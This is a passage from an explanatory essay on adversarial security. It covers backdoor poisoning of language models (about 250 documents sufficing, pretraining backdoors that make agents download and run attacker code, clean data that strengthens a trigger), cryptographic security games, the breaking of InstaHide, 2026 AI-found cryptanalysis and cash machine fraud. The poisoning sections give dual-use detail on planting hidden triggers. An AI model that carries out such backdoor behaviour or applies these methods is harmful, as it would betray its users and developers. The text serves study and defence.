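Earlier experiments assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the training text, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, 0.1% is 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They pretrained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They increased the amount of training text in proportion to model size, so the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the text and ran each set-up three times.

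The backdoor made the model produce gibberish after the trigger. Anthropic explains that this behaviour is easy to measure straight after pretraining, whereas many harmful behaviours show up reliably only after further training. The researchers measured the output's perplexity, or how unpredictable it was, and a rise of 50 already meant visibly degraded text. Perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size with 250 documents, but the attack failed with 100.

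Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest, yet the attack worked about equally well on both. The pattern also held in fine-tuning, a shorter stage in which developers train a finished model on selected examples. The backdoor used at this stage made the model comply with harmful requests, and raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely reduced its success.

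One possible reason, based on the SpamBayes arithmetic, is that more clean text adds no evidence against a trigger that never occurs in it. By contrast, more honest mail would help to protect "meeting", because much of it contains that word. Souly and colleagues point to another factor: larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset the extra clean data.

Adding clean data helps against corrupted text that has no trigger. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026), a model's overall loss of quality grew as a power of the share of corrupted text. A developer who doubles the clean data can therefore expect less damage from random corrupted text, but can't assume the same for a backdoor.

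### How far the result reaches

Anthropic doubts that the number of poisoned documents was ever the attacker's main problem. The attacker first has to get text into the training set, and anyone who could guarantee that one web page would be included could make that page longer.

The gibberish backdoor is also a very simple behaviour. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) accepts the result but argues that it doesn't prove that 250 documents could make a frontier model steal data. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether their pretraining backdoors survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant.

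Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether a harmful backdoor planted during pretraining would survive later training on clean data. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then trained the models on only clean data to operate a computer. The backdoor made a model issue a command that would download and run an attacker's program. With the more effective of two triggers, the 4-billion-parameter model issued the command at least once in 32 attempts on 93% of test prompts. The figures for the smaller models were 52% and 13%.

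Smaller amounts of poison worked much less well. With the weaker trigger, one run of the largest model had a success rate of 20% by the same measure, which fell to 1.4% when the researchers cut the poison to 2,500 documents. That is ten times as many documents as Souly and colleagues needed, for a far weaker effect. The result shows that 250 documents isn't a general threshold, but Hu and colleagues kept the size of the training set fixed, so they couldn't tell whether the number or the percentage of poisoned documents matters for this behaviour.

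Evidence on whether clean training removes a backdoor is mixed. Souly and colleagues found that further clean pretraining slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model's language. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), clean training on human preferences deactivated a backdoor planted during fine-tuning. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, the same kind of preference training left a backdoor almost unchanged. The studies planted different behaviours at different stages, so a developer can't assume that later training will remove a backdoor planted earlier.

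### Clean data that strengthens a trigger

In the experiments so far, clean data at worst failed to help, but *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found cases where it made the backdoor work.

In one experiment, researchers told a language model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers, containing no German words, for a user called Michael. A fresh copy of the model fine-tuned on these poisoned lists never answered ordinary questions in German. When the researchers added 100,000 clean lists, which the original model had written for other users, the fine-tuned model answered in German 72% of the time if the prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise. Extra training time doesn't explain the change, because training for equally long on the poisoned lists alone had no effect. Training on twenty times as many poisoned lists, without clean ones,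 produced German in at most 4% of answers.

Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression model. In the poisoned data, the number task and the name Michael always occur together, so training can link German to either. It favours the task, which is the more prominent feature, and the link then has no effect in ordinary conversation. The clean lists contain the same task without the German influence, which leaves the name as the better explanation. For p poisoned and n clean examples, the model predicts:

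share of the trait shown = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + q·n))

Here q runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one. The constants a and c reflect how hard it is for training to link the trait to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give 3%. Adding 100,000 clean examples raises this to 76% if they match perfectly, but leaves it at 3% if they are unrelated. Adding more clean data can't raise the result above 1/(1 + c/p), which depends only on the number of poisoned examples, p.

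The experiments broadly agree with the regression. When general instruction data replaced the clean lists, the model produced no German, and even with 100,000 clean lists it needed about 500 poisoned ones to learn the backdoor. The regression doesn't explain every result, since another model learned the backdoor from poisoned lists alone once there were about 50,000.

Clarke and colleagues worked mostly with two small language models and didn't test pretraining. They cite earlier experiments in which clean data weakened a poison or made no difference. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) likewise found that mixing in clean data can weaken an attack if the defender has enough trusted data. Clean data can therefore help or hurt the defender, depending on how it relates to the poison.

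This is a serious problem for any defence that tests training data piece by piece. A developer who trained a model on the 5,000 poisoned lists alone would find nothing wrong. RONI adds one example at a time, so it would probably also miss a backdoor that needs hundreds. RONI can't detect the damage unless the quiz happens to contain the trigger, for the same reason that it missed most focused attacks.

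Clarke and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, removing features that reveal where each example came from, such as templates or tags, before mixing data from different sources. Hu and colleagues recommend favouring trusted sources, but warn that a filter would have to catch nearly every poisoned document. They consider it more practical to check an agent's commands before they run, which works whatever the trigger is.

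### Deployed models and accidental poison

Attackers have plausible ways to poison models. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of the text in Wikipedia, or about 0.27% of one widely used training dataset. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026), in *Trained to betray*, warn that poisoned datasets and model checkpoints (saved copies of a model) can lead coding agents to run malicious code.

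There is much less public evidence that outsiders have poisoned a deployed language model. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) describes a Reddit group with 46,000 followers devoted to data poisoning, and reports that misinformation groups once got DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to repeat a false story that Donald Trump had died of rabies. A search summary can draw on pages retrieved at the time of the search, so this doesn't show that anyone's training data changed a model. The lack of confirmed cases is only mildly reassuring, because a developer could release a poisoned model without noticing. Hu and colleagues' poisoned models did as well as clean ones on ordinary tests.

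Training data can be harmful even when no attacker has tampered with it. When Nelson ran RONI on ordinary mail, removing the rejected messages raised the share of spam that the filter caught from 80% to 87%. Some genuine, correctly labelled emails had apparently been making it worse at catching spam. Nelson also cites a study of an attack detector that learns what normal network traffic looks like. Routing outages during training distorted its model of normal traffic and made it significantly worse at detecting attacks.

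Language model developers could accidentally create a backdoor in the way Clarke and colleagues describe. They often train one model on the outputs of several specialised ones. If the model that supplies the medical examples has an unwanted trait, its outputs could act as the poison, the medical subject matter as the trigger, and the other models' good examples as the contrasting clean data. The new model might then show the trait only when someone asks a medical question.

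A safety measure called inoculation prompting carries a similar risk. Developers who have to train a model on examples of bad behaviour add an instruction to behave that way, hoping the model will behave well without it. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned a model on examples of cheating at a task, each with such an instruction. When they tested the model with the instruction, 6.7% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, meaning harmful or hostile to human interests, compared with 4.3% before fine-tuning. When they replaced four fifths of the training examples with examples without cheating, each with an ordinary instruction, the rate rose to 15.7%.

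## How cryptography defines security

Nelson ran the focused attack against RONI and found that RONI misses it. Cryptographers, who design ciphers and digital signatures, try to rule out such failures in advance. They first define what an attacker can do and what counts as a win. They then call a scheme secure only if no attacker with realistic computing power can win, even with a method nobody has thought of yet.

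### Everything public except the key

An encryption scheme uses a key to turn a readable message, the plaintext, into an unreadable ciphertext. In *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs listed six requirements for military ciphers. The second was that the system must be able to fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. This became Kerckhoffs' principle, which cryptographers now take to mean that one should assume the attacker knows everything except the key.

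Under Kerckhoffs's principle, a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. One reason is that an army can change a key in minutes but may need years to replace a cipher machine in every unit. A public design also lets outside experts look for flaws before an enemy does.

Keeping only the key secret gives the defender an enormous advantage. A 128-bit key has 2^128 possible values, or about 3.4 × 10^38. An attacker who tests a trillion keys a second would need about five billion billion years on average to find the right one. Adding one bit to the key doubles the attacker's search time but barely slows encryption.

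In *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems*, Shannon (1949) proved that a cipher can withstand even an attacker with unlimited computing power, but only if the key is at least as long as all the messages it protects. Few people can exchange keys that long, so practical ciphers meet a weaker standard, under which an attack may exist as long as it requires more computation than any attacker could carry out.

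### Security as a game

By the late 1970s cryptographers had invented public-key encryption, in which anyone can encrypt a message with a published key but only the holder of a matching private key can decrypt it. In the basic form of RSA, the best known of the early schemes, a given message always produces the same ciphertext. Someone who intercepts an encrypted vote can therefore learn it without decrypting it, by encrypting "yes" and "no" with the published key and seeing which one matches.

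Goldwasser and Micali (1984), in *Probabilistic Encryption*, set a much stronger requirement. An eavesdropper who sees the ciphertext should not be able to efficiently work out anything about the message that they couldn't work out without it. This is hard to check directly because it covers every possible fact about the message. They therefore also defined a simpler test, which a scheme passes if an attacker cannot tell the encryptions of two messages apart, and proved that any scheme that passes also meets the broader requirement.

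Bellare, Desai and colleagues (1997), in *A Concrete Security Treatment of Symmetric Encryption*, adapted the test to ciphers in which sender and receiver share one secret key. The chosen-plaintext game goes like this:

1. A referee picks a random key and flips a fair coin to get a secret bit b, which is 0 or 1.
2. The attacker sends the referee any messages it likes and receives their encryptions.
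3. The attacker chooses two messages of equal length, m₀ and m₁.
4. The referee encrypts m₀ if b is 0 and m₁ if b is 1, and sends back the result.
5. The attacker can ask for more encryptions, including encryptions of m₀ and m₁.
6. The attacker guesses b.

The attacker's score is its advantage:

advantage = |Pr[correct guess] − 1/2|

Guessing by coin flip gives an advantage of 0, and being right 60% of the time gives 0.1. The maximum is 1/2. An attacker that is always wrong also scores 1/2, because reversing every guess would make it always right. A scheme is secure in this game if every attacker that runs in feasible time has a negligible advantage. Formally, negligible means that the advantage shrinks faster than one divided by any polynomial in the length of the key. The two messages must have equal length because encryption doesn't normally hide a message's length.

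Letting the attacker choose messages is realistic, because it has happened in war. In 1942, American codebreakers suspected that "AF" in Japanese messages meant Midway. They had the base there report a water shortage over a channel that Japan could read, and soon intercepted an encrypted Japanese message saying that AF was short of water.

### Why a cipher needs randomness

Suppose a cipher is deterministic, so that under a given key the same message always gives the same ciphertext. The attacker chooses "SELL" as m₀ and "HOLD" as m₁, and receives the ciphertext of one of them. It then asks for an encryption of "SELL" and compares the two ciphertexts. If they match, b is 0; otherwise b is 1. The attacker is right every time, so its advantage is |1 − 1/2| = 1/2.

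This attack works on every deterministic cipher. A longer key wouldn't help, since the attacker never tries to find the key. Outside the game, someone watching a trader's encrypted orders could learn what an encrypted "SELL" looks like one day and recognise it every day after.

Adding fresh randomness to each encryption fixes this. For example, the sender can pick a random 128-bit number, encrypt it with the key, and use the result to mask the message. The sender includes the random number with the masked message so that the receiver can remove the mask. Asking for "SELL" again now gives a different ciphertext, and comparing the two helps the attacker only if the same random number comes up twice. If the attacker requests 2^40 encryptions, about a trillion, the chance that any of them reuses the number from step 4 is at most 2^40/2^128, or roughly 3 in 10^27. By contrast, the spam filter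 with the 0.1% miss rate would probably fail within a thousand attempts.

The guarantee covers only attackers limited to the powers that the game allows. Bleichenbacher (1998) showed this by attacking a version of RSA encryption that web servers used at the time. The attacker sent a server roughly a million altered ciphertexts and noted which ones the server rejected as badly formatted. The pattern of rejections let the attacker decrypt a recorded message. The chosen-plaintext game doesn't let the attacker submit ciphertexts and learn from the responses, so cryptographers now usually require security in a stronger game, where the attacker can also ask for the decryption of any ciphertext except the one whose contents it has to guess. Neither game covers a thief who films a cardholder typing a PIN or measures how much power a chip draws.

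### Proof by reduction

Nobody can test a cipher against every possible attacker, so cryptographers prove that any successful attack on it would solve a mathematical problem they believe is hard. This is called a proof by reduction, and the belief that the problem is hard is called the hardness assumption.

Goldwasser and Micali's own scheme shows how it works. It encrypts one bit at a time. The owner picks two secret prime numbers and publishes their product N. In a toy version, the primes are 7 and 11, so N is 77. The owner also publishes a number that is not a square modulo either prime, such as 6. (A number is a square modulo 7 if it leaves the same remainder as some square number when divided by 7. Apart from multiples of 7, the squares leave remainders of 1, 2 or 4.)

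To encrypt 0, the sender picks a random number r and sends the remainder when r² is divided by 77. To encrypt 1, the sender multiplies r² by 6 before dividing.

| Random r | Encryption of 0 | Encryption of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 24 |
| 3 | 9 | 54 |
| 10 | 23 | 61 |

The owner decrypts by dividing the ciphertext by 7. The numbers in the middle column leave remainders of 4, 2 and 2, which are squares modulo 7, so the bit is 0. Those on the right leave 3, 5 and 5, which are not, so the bit is 1. An eavesdropper can't do this without knowing the primes. Anyone can factor 77, but a real N has hundreds of digits.

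Suppose a program is given N, the published non-square and a number z that is a square either modulo both primes or modulo neither. The hardness assumption is that no efficient program can tell which is the case noticeably better than a coin flip.

Suppose someone has a program that breaks the encryption by telling an encrypted 0 from an encrypted 1 with 60% accuracy. To solve the puzzle, they give the program N and the published non-square, with z as the ciphertext. If z is a random square, it looks exactly like an encryption of 0, and otherwise it looks exactly like an encryption of 1. The program's guess about the bit therefore solves the puzzle with 60% accuracy. If the assumption is true, no such program can exist, however it is designed.

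The proof assumes that the puzzle is hard but doesn't prove it. Proving that would also show that P and NP differ, which would settle a famous open question in computer science. Cryptographers believe the assumption because mathematicians have studied such problems for a long time without finding a fast method. Reductions let many different schemes rest on one problem, so mathematicians can concentrate their efforts on attacking it. If someone finds a fast method for solving that problem, all of those schemes lose their guarantee.

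### The dispute over "provable security"

Longer messages weaken the guarantee. For a message of 1,000 bits, the standard argument shows only that an attacker with an advantage of 0.1 leads to a puzzle solver with an advantage of at least 0.0001, which means it could be right just 50.01% of the time. Making that solver reliable would require running it on about 100 million disguised copies of one puzzle and taking the majority answer. If the puzzle takes 2^80 steps to solve at some key length, the theorem therefore rules out only attacks that take fewer than about 2^53 steps. A processor doing a billion steps a second would finish that many in under four months, so the proof doesn't exclude an attack of that length, though there may be none.

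Losses of this kind were among Koblitz and Menezes's main complaints in *Another Look at "Provable Security"*, circulated in 2004 and published in 2007. They found that people cited proofs to support practical key lengths at which the theorems guaranteed very little. They also objected to the word "proof", which suggests certainty to anyone who doesn't read the conditions, and preferred "reductionist argument".

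Their most awkward example for the other side was OAEP, a way of preparing messages for RSA encryption. Bellare and Rogaway published it in 1994 with a security proof, and standards bodies adopted it. In 2001, after engineers had relied on the proof for seven years, Shoup found that it did not establish security in the stronger game, where the attacker can request decryptions. Other cryptographers repaired the proof for RSA within the year, although the new reduction was much looser.

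Theorists responded sharply to the essay. In *On Post-Modern Cryptography*, Goldreich (2006) wrote that answering it felt "ridiculous" and said it reflected a misunderstanding of a quarter-century of research. Damgård (2007) was milder in *A "Proof-Reading" of Some Issues in Cryptography*, arguing that theorists and practitioners both often overlook what a security result means in practice and should think about it more carefully.

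The OAEP case partly supports both the critics and the defenders of security proofs. The proof was wrong, but because Bellare and Rogaway had written down an exact claim, Shoup could show precisely where it failed, and others could repair the proof without changing the scheme. Koblitz and Menezes are right that a designer who has a proof must still check the key length and look for attacks, but this is a reason to state theorems with their numbers rather than do without them.

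### What machine learning can borrow

Machine learning has taken over one definition in this style very successfully. Dwork, McSherry and colleagues (2006), in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*, introduced what researchers now call differential privacy. Take two datasets, D and D′, that differ in one person's record. A randomised procedure M that analyses the data is private to degree ε if, for every set S of possible results,

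Pr[M(D) is in S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) is in S]

If ε is 0.1, including a person's record can raise the probability of any result by at most about 10.5%. This holds even if the attacker knows everyone else's record, and it needs no hardness assumption. However, M has to add random noise, which makes its results less accurate.

The definition works because "differ in one record" has an exact meaning, as does "guess b correctly" in the encryption game. Many goals in machine learning have no exact definition. Whether a stop sign with stickers on it still looks like a stop sign depends on how people see it. Whether an answer about chemistry is harmful can depend on who asked and what they do next. A researcher can instead prove a theorem about a condition a computer can check, such as a limit on how much each pixel changes, but an attacker can still use a sticker that exceeds the limit.

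A classifier also lacks a secret that works like a key. A spam filter's weights may be confidential, but Lowd and Meek's spammer could find the best words with about 60,000 test messages. Adding 16 bits to a cipher's key multiplies the attacker's search by more than 60,000. Designers of classifiers know of no setting where a small increase has a similar effect.

Designers of machine learning systems can still borrow cryptography's practice of publishing a threat model exact enough for an outsider to prove them wrong. Cryptographic methods can also show what a defence can't do, and researchers have used them to prove limits on filters that screen prompts for chat models.

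### InstaHide

Hospitals that want to train a model together may not be allowed to show each other their patients' scans. InstaHide, which Huang, Song and colleagues (2020) described in *InstaHide*, was meant to let them share disguised images that a model could still learn from. For each training image, the scheme does the following:

1. Pick several other images, some of them private and some from a large public collection.
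2. Blend them all, giving each image a random weight so that the weights add up to 1.
3. Flip the sign of each pixel value at random, so that +0.3 may become −0.3.

The model trains on the blends, with labels blended in the same proportions, and loses little accuracy. Huang and colleagues compared the fresh random choices for each image to a key used only once. They argued that an attacker trying to work out which images had gone into a blend would face something like a known hard search problem. This argument covers one way of attacking the scheme, but they had not defined a game or proved that every successful attack would solve the hard problem.

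Huang and colleagues published a challenge with 5,000 encodings of 100 private images. Carlini, Deng and colleagues (2021), in *Is Private Learning Possible with Instance Encoding?*, recovered recognisable versions of the private images without doing the hard search. They first dropped the sign of every pixel value, which undid the third step because the random flips had hidden only the signs. They then trained a neural network to detect whether two encodings shared a private image, used its outputs to group the encodings, and solved for the private image that best explained each group. The public images acted as noise, which largely cancelled out because each private image had gone into dozens of encodings.

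A standard game would have exposed the problem early. Suppose the attacker chooses a plain grey image and one with strong black and white stripes. A blend that includes the striped image would still show faint stripes after the sign flips, so the attacker would very probably guess right far more than half the time.

InstaHide was meant to hide images while still letting a model learn from them, and these aims conflict. A good cipher's output is useless without the key, even to a training algorithm. A model can learn from InstaHide's output only because information about the images survives in it. Carlini and colleagues also proved that, under a strict definition of privacy, encodings of this kind can't both protect the data and allow accurate learning. Homomorphic encryption avoids the conflict by allowing calculations on data that stays encrypted. The result is also encrypted, and the process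 takes far more computing power than working on unencrypted data.

### When the hardness assumption gives way

InstaHide failed because it had no definition of security. A scheme with a sound definition and a correct proof can still fail if its hardness assumption is false, and since December 2026 that possibility has no longer been remote.

Most public-key cryptography in use rests on one of two problems. RSA depends on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. Elliptic-curve cryptography, which Koblitz and Victor Miller proposed independently in 1985, uses points on a curve that can be added to give other points. Adding a point to itself n times is quick, but finding n from the starting point and the result seems to be very slow. For a well-chosen 256-bit curve, the best published method for an ordinary computer takes about 2^128 steps. A large quantum computer, which nobody has built,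 would solve both problems quickly, so NIST has issued post-quantum standards that rest on other problems. One of these, which concerns grids of points called lattices, is to solve a large system of equations that each contain a small random error.

Cryptographers trust all of these problems to be hard because attempts to break them have failed. In 2026, AI models began to produce attacks too. *Some thoughts about Anthropic’s new cryptanalysis results* (Green, 2026) describes how Anthropic's Claude Mythos produced an attack on the HAWK signature scheme in July and a better attack on a version of the AES cipher with fewer scrambling rounds than the real one. In September, *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (Pimpale, 2026) warned that public-key encryption depends on shaky mathematical assumptions that AI might break.

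Two announcements followed within a week. On 30 November, Anthropic published AI-discovered results on structured lattices, whose regular pattern keeps keys short but may also give attackers something to exploit. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, reports that the results suggest two post-quantum algorithms, including the standard ML-KEM, are weaker in theory than expected. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, judged that the attack would need a quantum computer and resources "of astronomical proportions", and that attacks by ordinary computers had not improved. Goldwasser, who co-wrote the 1984 definition, also co-founded a company that sells homomorphic encryption. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, quote Anthropic's assessment that the results "lower our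 long-term confidence in structured lattices".

In the other announcement, a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI disclosed that, while testing unreleased models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that already protects the internet. They had reported the weaknesses to the US government and saw no immediate threat to the public. They added that the findings are unrelated to the lattice papers and don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which use different mathematics.

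*OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had briefed Britain's National Cyber Security Centre on the discovery. The Centre's chief technical officer called it new and valid and agreed that it posed no immediate threat.

### What the companies have not disclosed

Anthropic and OpenAI have not named the affected algorithms, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. Johnson points out that neither company nor the government has explained whether the findings weaken the algorithms or break them completely.

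Cryptographers call an algorithm "broken" if it turns out to be weaker than expected, as Schneier (2026) explained in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*. Suppose, with invented figures, that an attack on a 256-bit curve takes 2^100 steps instead of 2^128. Computers doing a million billion steps a second would still need about 40 million years. If the attack took 2^70 steps, they would need two weeks. A cryptographer would call the curve broken in both cases, although only the second attack would be practical.

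Outsiders have searched for clues in guidance that the NSA published on 2 December. It told operators of the most sensitive US networks to look for several older methods, including all elliptic curves except two large ones. Schneier inferred that someone had found a weakness in elliptic curves, and later heard from a source he considered reliable that P-256, a very common 256-bit curve, was "broken" in the cryptographers' sense. Matishak and Martin note that none of the listed methods had been approved for those networks, so the guidance alone is weak evidence. But the NSA also dropped an earlier objection and allowed operators to use a widely available hybrid of a 256-bit curve and ML-KEM, which Schneier sees as a sign of haste.

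Slashdot's *Anthropic, OpenAI Found Flaw In Weaker Version of Elliptic Curve Cryptography* (2026) relays a New York Times report of a weakness in one version of elliptic-curve cryptography that an attacker could exploit without a quantum computer. If the report is correct, one of the two main assumptions behind public-key cryptography is false for at least some of the curves in use, although nobody has published how much work the attack takes.

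### Trust earned by surviving attacks

In their joint statement, Anthropic and OpenAI describe their testing as normal practice, since "systems earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them". Goldwasser makes the same argument. The rule is reasonable, but the evidence it yields depends on who has tried to break the system. The companies found weaknesses that had always been there. Spammers defeat a filter by changing their messages, but here the mathematics stayed the same and only the searchers changed. Decades of failed attacks by people were evidence that people would keep failing, much as a filter's test set is evidence about similar mail.

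This should also make engineers cautious about the replacements. Schneier was at first surprised that the NSA wanted to hurry towards post-quantum algorithms, since they are newer and less studied and so might be more vulnerable to AI. The companies say the standards are unaffected, but that covers only the weaknesses they have found so far, and independent cryptographers can't examine their evidence. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, observes that NIST seemed to be referring only to the published lattice research when it affirmed its confidence in the standards on 3 December. Soghoian believes the experts who have seen the private findings had to promise secrecy.

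Future attacks may be harder to learn about too. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026) reports, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the agency is considering sweeping limits on AI companies' research in this area. According to Soghoian's summary of the underlying Reuters report, the NSA had already shut down the companies' research and proposed security clearances and a "first look" at findings for any future work. Barrett's *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (8 December 2026) reports that the agency disputes reports that it asked for a pause. Restrictions would give defenders time to replace weak algorithms, but would also reduce the public testing that trust in the new ones depends on. Goldwasser, Schneier and Soghoian all doubt that restrictions would keep others from making the same discoveries for long.

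Cryptographers have an advantage over the designers of spam filters when an assumption fails. Because their proofs state the assumption, they can list the schemes that depend on it and switch to schemes that depend on something else. They can also hedge with a hybrid key exchange, which combines a key from an elliptic curve with one from a lattice scheme, so an attacker has to break both.

Switching takes time, though. An order that President Trump signed in June gives US agencies until 2030 to protect key exchange in their most important systems and until 2035 to finish the migration. Anthropic and OpenAI have moved their own deadline up by several years, to the first half of 2027. Meeting these deadlines won't protect messages that someone has already intercepted, because nobody can re-encrypt a copy that an adversary has stored. The NSA warns that adversaries are collecting encrypted data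 now to decrypt it later.

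## Cash machine fraud and attacks outside the cryptographic model

A hybrid key exchange protects a bank's messages even if one of its two algorithms fails, but it can't stop a clerk from printing an extra card. Cash machines brought cryptography into commercial use in the 1970s, and their designers prepared for expert codebreakers. In *Why Cryptosystems Fail* (1993), Ross Anderson of the University of Cambridge examined how thieves had taken money from the machines and found that hardly any of them had attacked the cryptography.

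Evidence was hard to get, because British banks denied that their systems were ever at fault. In 1992 hundreds of customers began a class action over "phantom withdrawals", debits they said they had not made, and hired Anderson as an expert. He interviewed former bank employees and criminals, analysed victims' statements and searched the literature. He had also designed cryptographic equipment for the financial sector in the 1980s.

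Anderson's count of skilled attacks is a minimum, because a skilled theft that left no trace would show up only as another unexplained withdrawal.

### How a bank derived a PIN

Most cash machines used a variant of an IBM method. The bank encrypted the customer's account number with a secret "PIN key", using a published cipher called the Data Encryption Standard (DES), and made the PIN from the result. Anderson gives this example:

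| Step | Value |
|---|---|
| Account number | 8807012345691715 |
| After encryption with DES | A2CE126C69AEC82D |
| Letters replaced by digits | 0224126269042823 |
| Natural PIN (first four digits) | 0224 |
| Offset | 6565 |
| Customer's PIN | 6789 |

In the third row, the letters A through F become the digits 0 through 5. The bank then adds the offset digit by digit without carrying: 0 + 6 = 6, 2 + 5 = 7, 2 + 6 = 8 and 4 + 5 = 9. The offset lets customers choose their own PIN but adds no security.

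Anyone with the PIN key could forge a card for any account. Banks were therefore supposed to keep it in a security module, essentially a PC in a safe, so that programmers saw keys and PINs only in encrypted form. Two officials each carried half of a cash machine's own key to the branch. These controls were meant to ensure that systematic fraud would require at least two bank employees to collude.

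### How thieves got the money

The main causes of phantom withdrawals were program errors, cards stolen from the post and theft by bank staff, according to a 1994 journal version of *Why Cryptosystems Fail*.

Banks in English-speaking countries dismissed about 1% of their staff each year, many of them for petty theft. Anderson estimated that a bank with 50,000 employees that issued cards and PINs through its branches could expect staff to steal them about twice per working day. In Hastings, a clerk issued an extra card for a customer's account and made 43 withdrawals of £200. The bank's posted statements left out any item already shown on a cash machine statement, so the clerk could hide the thefts by getting statements from a cash machine. When the customer complained, the bank didn't believe her, and the thefts came to light only because the clerk confessed. At another bank, losses rose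 tenfold after a manager cut costs by abolishing the rule that two people must control unissued cards and PINs.

Outsiders exploited careless procedures. Two men in Winchester watched customers type their PINs, picked up their discarded receipts, and copied the account numbers onto blank cards. A technician in New York had used the same trick years earlier to steal more than $80,000. One make of cash machine paid out ten banknotes whenever someone typed a 14-digit test sequence. A bank printed the sequence in its branch manual, and three years later a series of losses suddenly began.

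A thief with a stolen card and three tries should have a 1 in 3,333 chance of guessing the PIN. Some banks had made the odds much better:

- One bank issued credit card PINs whose first and last digits added up to the same total as the middle two. Only 670 PINs fit this rule. Offline terminals could use the rule to check a PIN without the key, so thieves could use stolen cards there by entering a PIN such as 4455, which also fitted the bank's rule for debit cards.
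- Another bank told customers to hide their PIN in a grid of random letters by marking its digits with a four-letter word. A grid might contain only about two dozen such words, so a thief who found it with the card had a 1 in 8 chance.
- A small institution gave every customer the same PIN because of a programming error. At another, a programmer who planned to forge cards arranged for the system to issue only three different PINs. Both problems went unnoticed for a long time, because strict handling rules kept employees from seeing any PIN except their own.

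One large bank wrote the encrypted PIN on the card's magnetic strip without linking it to the account number. *Banking and Bookkeeping*, a chapter of Anderson's 2020 textbook, describes how the fraudster Andrew Stone discovered this by chance. Stone put his wife's account number on his own card and found that he could withdraw her money with his own PIN. The trick worked on any account at the bank and required no decryption.

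Many banks had also never bought security modules, the hardware meant to protect their keys. At least 1,000 American banks in the Visa and Mastercard networks processed their own transactions, but only 300 of these processing centres had installed modules by late 1990. Without a module, a systems programmer could find the PIN key fairly easily, and the manual for one IBM product explained how.

### The attacks the designers had expected

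Anderson also lists more sophisticated weaknesses. Some modules generated keys from a clock, which left about a million possibilities instead of 2^56. Canadian researchers had estimated that searching for a key shared between banks would take about £30,000 of computer time. But only two of the cases in this part of his study led to losses, and he thought both could "just as easily be classed as implementation failures".

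The 1994 version counts two skilled attacks among hundreds of documented failures. In one, a telephone engineer in Japan recorded card data and PINs from a phone line. In the other, technicians reprogrammed a communications processor to approve every withdrawal from a machine where their accomplices were waiting.

Thieves had no need for skilled attacks as long as easier ones worked. Many banks had left the technical weaknesses open, yet thieves still preferred receipts and stolen post. The cryptography may partly explain why skilled attacks were rare, since a bank that sent every PIN unencrypted would have invited more wiretaps.

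Banks had imported their cryptographic expertise from governments and adopted the military threat model with it. Anderson, one of the engineers, recalls in *Banking and Bookkeeping* that they worried about the strength of ciphers and the quality of random numbers. Above all, they feared that a repairman would get a PIN key, which would force a bank to reissue millions of cards.

An adversarial model can be rigorous and still describe the wrong attacker, asset or entry point. Many of the thieves were clerks or people standing in the queue, but the designers had planned for an outsider with the skills of a signals intelligence agency. Stone could empty an account without learning its PIN, whose secrecy the designers had treated as the main thing to protect. Thieves also stole cards from letterboxes, which the designers overlooked when they guarded the computer and the phone line. Testing the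 cipher more thoroughly would not have revealed any of these mistakes.

### How banks handled complaints

If a PIN is secret and the system is secure, a customer who disputes a withdrawal must be wrong. British banks told such customers that they were lying or mistaken, or that a friend or relative had robbed them. The banks kept no central record of complaints, so they couldn't see patterns of fraud.

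The banks also misread their evidence. Most disputed withdrawals took place near the customer's home or workplace, a pattern that thefts by staff at the local branch would also produce. The banks argued that the customers must have been careless, because a security failure would produce withdrawals scattered at random around the country. Each theft by local staff therefore made the banks more confident in their systems.

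In June 1992, the minister responsible for bank regulation said that errors affected at most two of the three million cash machine transactions made each day. Once lawyers began asking about the rate during litigation, the official figure rose to 1 in 250,000, then 1 in 100,000, and then 1 in 34,000, or about 88 errors a day. Anderson's best guess was 1 in 10,000, or 300 a day. At that rate, about one in four people who used a cash machine weekly for 50 years would experience an error, compared with about one in 580 at the minister's rate. Anderson's number is only an estimate, but these errors harm customers even when there is no thief, so a threat model that covers only attackers leaves them out.

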